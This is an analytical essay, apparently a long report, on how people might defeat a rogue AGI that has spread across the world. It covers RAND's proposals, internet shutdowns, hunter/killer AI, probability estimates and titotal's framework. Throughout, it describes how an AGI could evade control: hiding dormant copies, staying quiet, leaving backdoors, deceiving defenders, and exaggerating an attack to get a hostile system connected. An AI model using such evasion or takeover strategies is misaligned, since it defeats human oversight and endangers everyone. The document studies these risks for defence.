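The fourth assumption holds only if other governments believe an extraordinary explanation within minutes. An American attempt to destroy an AGI this way would look to the Russian and Chinese governments like the start of a nuclear war. Warning them beforehand might help, but if the AGI could read government communications, the warning would also give it time to prepare.

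Vermeer thinks it very unlikely that all four assumptions would hold for a global attack. If people knew which buildings the AGI was using, they could cut off the electricity with far less damage than an electromagnetic pulse would cause. They would therefore be most tempted to use a pulse when they didn't know where the copies were, but then they couldn't tell whether the pulse would reach the copies.

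### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be less violent and might stop an AGI from sending copies to new places, but the internet has no central switch. Many thousands of organisations run their own parts of it and agree to carry each other's traffic, and when one route fails, traffic usually takes another. Engineers designed it this way so that accidents in one place would not disconnect everybody.

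Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes internet traffic. This would require control of most of the large companies that form the internet's backbone, at about the same time. Many of those companies are outside the United States. Some would refuse, and the monitoring systems of others might treat the change as a fault and reverse it automatically.

Another possibility is to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Organisations in the United States and allied countries run its top level, so Vermeer considers this somewhat more feasible. But the directory exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers. An AGI could store the numbers it needed beforehand, so disabling the directory might cut off most people while leaving the AGI connected.

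Physically disconnecting the cables would be harder for the AGI to get around, but Vermeer concludes that nobody could disconnect every route in time. More than 600 undersea cables are active or planned, and networks meet at more than a thousand exchange points. Satellites and private company networks provide further routes.

A partial shutdown would still help. Gruetzemacher points out that people can disrupt an AGI without disconnecting everything, though he expects it would keep spreading to some extent. If the available connections became a thousand times slower, sending 1.05 terabytes would take nearly ten days instead of 14 minutes.

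Slowing the internet would do much less to stop copies from working together than to stop the AGI from copying itself. A thousand words of instructions take up about 6,000 bytes, roughly 175 million times less than the weights, and would get through a slowed connection in a fraction of a second. Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge, so they could agree on a plan beforehand and carry it out without communicating.

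None of these measures would eradicate the AGI, because every copy that still had power would go on running. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, factories and public services would be failing. As long as its servers had electricity, the AGI could wait while the public grew more desperate to have the internet back. If people restored the internet before removing the copies, they would face roughly the same problem as before.

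### Using AI against AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has built them and their design is still speculative. He describes two types.

The first, digital vermin, is an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would be programs that copied themselves onto as many computers as possible and used up processing time on pointless calculations. They would not have to find or understand the AGI. By taking over computers it would otherwise use, they would leave it with less computing power, as an invasive species can starve a native one.

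Digital vermin would have to spread faster than the AGI could delete them, and adapt when it found a way to keep them out. They would also slow down computers the AGI had never touched, including those used by hospitals and by the people hunting the AGI. A built-in off-switch would make the vermin easier to remove afterwards. But the AGI might find and use it, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional, which suggests that the vermin would be released only in a desperate situation.

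The second type, hunter/killer AI, would search computers for copies of the AGI and remove them. It would do less collateral damage but need much more skill, because it would have to enter systems that the AGI was defending, recognise copies that were trying to hide, and avoid being fooled or taken over.

A similar idea has been tried on a small scale, with mixed results. In 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and installed the security update that blocked it. Welchia generated so much traffic while scanning for computers that it disrupted many networks. And Blaster was a simple program that did not resist removal.

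The main difficulty with hunter/killer AI is that people would want it to be both powerful and obedient. To beat an AGI that can act freely and adapt, the hunter may need similar freedom, including the ability to break into computers and make decisions faster than people can check them. But a system with those abilities could itself go rogue. If its developers restrict it to actions that people have approved, the AGI may outpace it. Vermeer is unsure whether a system can meet both requirements.

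The hunter would have the large advantage of being able to use compute legally. An AGI in hiding has to steal servers or rent them under false names, and it may lose them at any time. A government could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, as long as more compute makes an AI more capable.

Gruetzemacher argues that such AI tools would be more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for stopping one, because they cannot immediately cut off the power, chips or connections that an AGI needs. Vermeer's example of a combined strategy instead starts with AI tools, then restricts the internet, and uses electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort.

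Gruetzemacher's order seems better if the AGI is spreading quickly. If its copies doubled every month and a hunter removed 40 per cent of them a month, their number would still grow by 20 per cent a month. If slower connections first stretched the doubling time to four months, the same hunter would reduce their number by about 29 per cent a month. The hunter would still need some way to reach infected machines despite the restrictions, perhaps through staff who installed it by hand.

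### What RAND's conclusion does not rule out

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has spread across the world, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important. His paper, which he describes as preliminary, examines only worldwide measures that one country could take alone at short notice, so it does not show that humanity would lose.

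Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating one network from another. He also left out missile strikes on infrastructure and high-powered microwave weapons, because they would be hard to use everywhere. Each of these could still be useful in some places, and many local actions might work where a single global one would fail. Vermeer suggests that coordination before a crisis could make rapid local, regional and national responses possible.

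A national internet shutdown is much easier than a global one. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days, mainly by ordering a small number of companies to disconnect. If 50 governments gave similar orders on the same day, they would achieve much of what the United States could not do alone. Each would be acting under its own laws, so none would need to take control of another country's equipment.

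Owners could also search their own computers much better than outsiders could. A cloud company knows which servers it has, who rents them and what they normally do. It could isolate a group of servers, restart them from clean software and check them before reconnecting them. Thousands of companies could do this at once. Gruetzemacher suggests preparing a "safe mode" for data centres, so that machines restart in a restricted state after a loss-of-control incident.

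Coordinated action would leave gaps, because some governments would refuse to take part or would search badly, and nobody would search the smuggled chips. An AGI would probably move into these gaps. If countries holding 95 per cent of the world's AI compute cleaned their systems perfectly, the AGI could still be running on the other 5 per cent. Even counting only the sites in Epoch AI's database, that 5 per cent would equal nearly a fifth of the combined capacity of the five largest sites.

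People could also limit what hidden copies could do. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless computers under human control regularly renew their permission, with the check built into the hardware so that new software cannot remove it. He also wants every large power plant to have a physical shutdown that hacking cannot block. An AGI might then survive on hundreds of servers but be unable to use the machines it needed to win a war.

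*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this approach with older proposals to keep a dangerous AI in a box. People would try to stop the AI at the point where it could do harm, instead of confining it at its source. This suits a fight against scattered copies, because the defenders would not have to know where they were. But the defenders would have to install the protections before the fight began.

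### If the defenders have more compute and equally capable AI

People would have much better odds with AI systems that were as capable as the AGI and reliably on their side. If those systems had 99 per cent of the world's AI compute and the AGI had the rest, they could put about 99 times as much work into finding its copies and fixing software vulnerabilities as it could put into hiding and attacking.

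Even this advantage would not stop every attack. If the world's important software contained 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and each side found flaws at a rate proportional to its compute, the defenders would find about 990 of them first and the AGI about ten. The AGI could use its ten immediately, while the defenders would have to persuade millions of owners to install patches for the rest. The AGI would still have far fewer ways in than it would against people working alone.

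A large lead in compute would also give people time. Suppose the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a factor of 3.3 a year. If an AGI started with 1 per cent of that compute and doubled its hardware every four months, and nobody removed any copies, it would need about five years to catch up with the defenders. If it doubled its hardware every month, it would need less than eight months. These estimates leave out improvements in software, which could help either side.

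Greater numbers would be less useful if the war depended on a single insight. Ninety-nine systems can search 99 times as many servers as one can, but they may not think of a new weapon 99 times sooner, because some problems must be solved one step at a time. The defenders would also need physical resources, such as factories and laboratories, to turn their systems' ideas into protection. People start with nearly all of these resources, which probably gives the defenders an advantage unless the AGI has already taken some over.

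The weakest part of this hopeful case is that the defenders must trust their own AI systems. If one company's AGI turns out to be unaligned, people have reason to doubt equally capable systems, especially those trained in similar ways. Good behaviour in tests would not prove that these systems are aligned, for the reasons Bostrom gives. Copies of the same model would be particularly risky to use, since they might share the AGI's goals. If the defenders' systems changed sides, the defenders would have given their enemy most of the world's compute.

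People could reduce this risk by giving their AI systems jobs that require little freedom. One system might search a company's records for signs of the AGI and report what it found to staff, who would decide whether to disconnect a server. It would not need to break into anything, because the company would have given it access. Other systems, built by different developers, could check its reports. This approach would partly avoid the conflict between power and control that worries Vermeer, but it would be slower and would work only on computers whose owners cooperated.

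People who expected to lose might accept help from much less trustworthy AI systems. If they had a 30 per cent chance of winning alone, a 90 per cent chance with loyal AI systems and no chance with disloyal ones, they should use the systems whenever they thought the chance of loyalty was above one in three. A patient AGI could exploit this by making the attack look worse than it was, which might persuade a frightened government to connect a secretly hostile system to the networks it was trying to protect.

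## Whether one victory would be enough

Suppose people have switched off an AGI's servers, deleted every copy they could find, and seen no sign of it for a month. Their victory would last only if no file of its weights survived where anyone could run it, no hidden copy was still running, the computers it broke into no longer carried out its instructions, and nobody built the same thing again. People could collect good evidence on each condition, but they could not prove any of them.

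### Confirming that the AGI is gone

A running copy of an AGI uses electricity and usually sends data, but a file on a drive in a drawer does neither, so it is very hard to find. If the file is encrypted, it also looks like any other encrypted data. Developers save versions of a model during training and keep backups, so there would probably be several files to account for from the start, and spies or thieves might have taken others.

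Some people would also want to keep a copy of the AGI. Researchers would want to find out why it was unaligned, prosecutors would want evidence, and a military might hope to use it. If five organisations each kept a copy under guard, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of letting it escape, the chance of at least one escape within ten years would be about 40 per cent.

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was thorough. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a copy of the AGI has survived, and a search would find a surviving copy 90 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls to 9 per cent. A second, independent search that also found nothing would reduce it to 1 per cent. But if both teams looked only in data centres, both would miss a copy on a drive in somebody's house, so the second search would add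 almost no reassurance.

A stored copy of the AGI cannot run until a person or program loads it onto a suitable computer, so people could tolerate a few missing copies if they controlled every such computer. Controlling them all would become harder as hardware improved. If a server able to run the AGI cost $320,000 at the time of the victory, and the price of the same computing power halved every two years, it would cost $10,000 ten years later. Inspectors would then have to watch offices and homes as well as data centres.

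Hidden copies may still be running even if they show no activity, because a copy that had just seen the others destroyed would have good reason to stay quiet. Staff can also miss a copy that isn't hiding, as OpenAI's staff did after the Hugging Face attack.

An AGI could also leave a hidden way in, or a small program that waits for instructions, on computers that no longer run it. Restoring a computer from a backup removes these only if the backup is older than the break-in, and investigators may not know when the break-in happened. They also may not be able to trust their tools. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described how somebody could corrupt a compiler, the program that turns written code into working software. The compiler would add a hidden way into other programs and copy the corruption into new versions of itself, and anyone who checked the written code would find nothing wrong.

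People might decide that destroying every copy of the AI would do too much damage. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2022) imagines an AI with so many backups that people could destroy them all only by an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might instead confine the AI to one part of the world or agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still seek more power and would have more opportunities to get it.

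Even if the AGI were completely destroyed, people would still know how to build one. The research papers, chips and engineers would still exist, and a competitor might be only a few months behind. Unless people had worked out why the first AGI was unaligned, the next one might well be unaligned too. To prevent anybody from building another, governments would have to inspect data centres in every country with enough chips, and a government that cheated might gain an advantage.

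### Winning every time

A reader who replied to titotal's post about chess accepted that people would have a good chance of stopping an AGI caught below the winning threshold, but found little comfort in this. The reader argued that humanity would have to win every time, since it could stop thousands of such AGIs and still lose to the first one above the threshold.

If people have a chance *w* of winning each time, and the attempts are independent, their chance of winning all *n* attempts is *w*ⁿ:

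| Chance of winning each attempt | All of 5 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If people had a 95 per cent chance of defeating each attempt, they would probably lose at least once in 20 attempts. The table also shows how much they could gain by using a victory to prevent later attempts. At 95 per cent, cutting the number of attempts from 20 to five would raise the chance of winning them all from 36 to 77 per cent.

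Real attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from a failed attack and later AGIs could too. People could repair the weaknesses the AGI had used, look for the same warning signs in other systems and stop training similar models. Later AGIs would probably have read about the attack, and a patient one could avoid whatever had exposed the first one.

The outcome depends heavily on which side improves faster. Suppose people's chance of losing starts at 5 per cent. If they learn enough from each failed attack to halve that chance, they have a 90 per cent chance of never losing, however many attacks follow. But if the chance of losing grows by a tenth with each attack, because later AGIs are stronger, they have only a 4 per cent chance of winning all of the first 20 battles.

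The reader suggested that people could try to estimate the threshold and agree to keep every AI safely below it. This would be better than relying on a long series of victories. But companies would have commercial reasons to give their systems more ability and resources, and nobody knows how to measure the threshold with much confidence.

### Titotal's bullseye framework

Titotal is more hopeful about what people would learn from failed attacks. In titotal's "bullseye framework", AI developers are shooting at two targets. One is an AI that does not want to kill or enslave everyone, and the other is an AI that is capable of doing so. Humanity is safe if developers hit the first target before the second. Any particular AI belongs in one of four groups, which titotal names as follows:

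| | Could not conquer humanity | Could conquer humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Does not want to | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| Wants to | Warning shot | Human extinction |

An AI that wants to conquer humanity but lacks the means might attack anyway and lose. Titotal expects this to make the next takeover attempt harder, because people would know what the AI had tried and would monitor and regulate AI more closely. Titotal also expects the next AI to be less likely to want a takeover, because safety research would get more money and people, and researchers would have new evidence about how their methods fail.

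In one future titotal imagines, each new AI at first has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Some of the unfriendly ones rebel and fail. People respond with tighter controls and more research, and the chance of friendliness rises to one in a thousand in the next round and one in two in the round after. Friendly AGIs then help people guard against the others.

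In this story, the chance that an AI could conquer the world stays at one in a billion, because better monitoring cancels out the growth in computing power. If developers built a million AIs in each of the three rounds, there would be about a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one of them could conquer the world. But if monitoring did not keep up, and the chance for each AI grew tenfold every round, the overall chance would be over 10 per cent. Titotal doesn't claim that this future is likely, and the numbers are only illustrations. But the story shows that failed attacks protect people only if human defences improve about as fast as AI does.

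One reader of titotal's argument objected that a warning might make little difference if an AI attacked early because it expected stronger AIs to appear soon. If those AIs were unaligned, people would have very little time to use the warning, and if they were aligned, people would probably have been safe without it. This is a good objection when an AGI attacks for that reason, but an AGI could also attack early because it had misjudged its chances, and then the warning might come years before a more dangerous system existed.

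### How people respond to warnings

History gives some support to both hope and pessimism. Carlsmith notes that serious accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, and the problem was still worsening when he published his report in 2021. He accepts that the harm from an AI attack might be more immediate and easier to trace than that from climate change, which should make a response easier.

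Writers on AI risk disagree about the lesson of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, says Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as an example of people minimising a catastrophic risk. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog cites it as evidence that a disaster can make people give up a technology. Harms, in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objects that some nuclear power stations stayed open, that there was a later failure, and that people are still building new ones.

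Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is right that the reaction fell far short of a worldwide ban. A partial reaction can still be useful with nuclear power, because a country with fewer reactors has fewer chances of an accident. It would be less useful with AGI, because one country that kept developing it could endanger all the others.

A failed attack might also make countries race harder to build superintelligence. Harms thinks that if an AI attacked people with a biological weapon, governments would probably shut down private research into it and put huge resources into their own projects. There would then be fewer developers to watch, but each would be backed by an army and have a stronger reason to keep its work secret.

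People have some reason to distrust predictions of disaster. Shariatmadari mentions Malthus's warnings about population growth, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He adds that someone can be wrong about doom repeatedly and still be right in the end. Y2K is a less clear example of a failed prediction than it looks, because engineers spent years repairing software before 2000. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, others may later remember the warning as a false alarm.

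The incidents of 2026 are only a weak test of titotal's expectations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of aiming to conquer humanity, so in titotal's framework they were flawed tools. Companies still reacted partly as titotal would expect. They searched their records, tightened security and paused some training, though only for weeks. Bentham's Bulldog, asked by Harms what warning would be enough, suggested the first murder by an AI, or an AI that ran a long-standing criminal enterprise. None of the known incidents came close to a murder.

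Even a much clearer warning could be misread. Carlsmith warns that developers might train a system until they caught it in fewer lies, then wrongly think they had solved the problem. He adds that the period of visible failures could be very short. An AI that understands why power is useful may learn at about the same time how to avoid getting caught.

A victory could mislead people by making AGIs look easy to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the sceptics' most important open questions included whether AI systems would show harmful power-seeking behaviour. A failed takeover would settle that question, but if people won quickly and with few losses, some sceptics might conclude that people could beat the next AGI too.

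People might also forget the warning. Inspections and restrictions would cost money every year, and their success would be hard to see. After ten years without another attack, many of the officials in charge would have had no part in the original fight, and companies would be asking them to relax the rules.

### Combining the five conditions

To win, people must face the AGI while they can still beat it, notice it in time, decide to act, have means that work and make the result last. If each of these five conditions has an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent.

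Harms uses a very similar list to argue against Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 60 per cent chance that people would shut down a misaligned AI after a near miss and ban the technology. The AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then make the ban more or less permanent. If each of these five conditions has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is about one in three. Harms therefore calls the 60 per cent figure "insanely overconfident".

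Harms warns against this kind of multiplication elsewhere in the same essay. He accuses Bentham's Bulldog of what Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, making an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. People who do this often fail to update their estimates for the later steps after assuming that the earlier ones went as described. They may overlook other routes to the outcome, and they tend to give each step a moderate probability even when it should be close to certain.

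Harms uses an example about superintelligence to show how easily this can go wrong. Somebody who gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year would calculate a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a century. That result comes mostly from choosing 99 per cent for years that nobody knows anything about, even though it looks like a forecast. The argument from repetition has the same weakness, because it depends on invented figures for the chance of victory and the number of attempts.

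The five conditions are also correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that an AGI is careless or careful. Against a careless one, each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and against a careful one, 45 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives 17 per cent. But people would have a 77 per cent chance of beating the careless AGI and a 2 per cent chance of beating the careful one, so their real chance is:

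(0.5 × 0.95⁵) + (0.5 × 0.45⁵) ≈ 40 per cent

Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results would understate the chance of meeting them all, because one success makes the others more likely. An AGI that exposed itself while it was weak is probably careless, so people are more likely to find its copies too.

Some of the conditions could instead be less likely to hold when others do. An attack that killed thousands of people would make leaders much more willing to fight, but an AGI able to carry it out would probably be harder to beat. An AGI caught very early would be easier to switch off, but the evidence against it might be too weak to persuade anybody. In these cases, the chance of meeting all the conditions could be lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

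A low product also doesn't mean that the AGI would win the rest of the time. If its plan needed five steps with a 70 per cent chance each, it too would have only a 17 per cent chance of success. The combined probability of a victory by people or by the AGI would then be about a third. The other outcomes would include people switching off the AGI without a fight, a long stalemate and an agreement to share power.

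The product of the probabilities is more useful for deciding where to put effort than for predicting who would win. If four conditions have a 90 per cent chance each and the fifth has 30 per cent, the product is about 20 per cent. Raising the fifth to 60 per cent would increase the product to 39 per cent, while making the other four certain would increase it only to 30 per cent.

### Published estimates

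Carlsmith's report contains the published figures that come closest to answering this question. It considers AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about what would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

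The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
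| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that are attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | about 5% | 1% |

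The fifth premise is the most relevant to whether people could defeat an unaligned AGI. Carlsmith's estimate of 40 per cent implies a 60 per cent chance that people would stop AI systems that had already done more damage than Chernobyl, which he says cost about $770 billion. The superforecasters' estimate of 5 per cent implies a 95 per cent chance. Carlsmith thinks the situation would look dire, but that there is a very big difference between that much damage and the loss of all human power.

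Carlsmith uses "correction" for any way of stopping an AI from getting or keeping power, including product recalls, new laws and international agreements, so neither figure is the chance of winning a battle. The premise also covers the combined effect of many AI systems, not just a fight with one.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, without publishing new figures for each premise. The superforecasters' lower numbers did not change his mind much. He explains in *Superforecasting the premises* that he did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how much to trust their record on such long-term questions. He also thinks the last premise is largely philosophical.

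The superforecasters' answers may be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying their median answers to the six premises gives about 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate was 1 per cent. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, so the gap could be partly a statistical accident.

Eleven other reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the probability of the fifth premise, with a median of 50 per cent and a range from below 1 to 95 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, gave 95 per cent. He saw many ways people might never get a suitable warning, and he doubted they would respond well to one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave 20 per cent. He thought good cybersecurity, control over compute and help from other AI would make correction fairly easy unless takeoff was very fast or many systems deceived people together for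 a long time.

Soares was among the most pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent to the three premises of a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, for an overall risk of 77 per cent. The third premise is that misaligned systems in use would disempower people badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith had put at only 20 per cent. Soares thought even 77 per cent was probably too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy.

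In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a newer estimate, which Harms reports as a 2.6 per cent overall risk from misaligned AI. The estimate is low mainly because Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about alignment. If alignment fails, the blogger gives a 60 per cent chance that people would react to a near miss by shutting AI down and, if they didn't, a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence could not defeat humanity. Together these imply a 68 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe after alignment fails, which is close to Carlsmith's 60 per cent. Yudkowsky prefers not to give specific probabilities, but Harms guesses that he is about 99 per cent sure of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment.

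These numbers are too unstable to settle the question. Carlsmith found that using plausible low and high values for his premises gave an overall risk of about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. The estimates are more useful for showing where forecasters disagree. Superforecasters thought building aligned systems would be harder than Carlsmith did, but were much more confident that people would prevent or stop the worst failures.

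The period that an estimate covers also matters. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, sceptics and worried people disagreed less about AI risk over longer periods. Someone can be fairly confident that people would defeat the first unaligned AGI but doubt that they could keep defeating its successors for a century.
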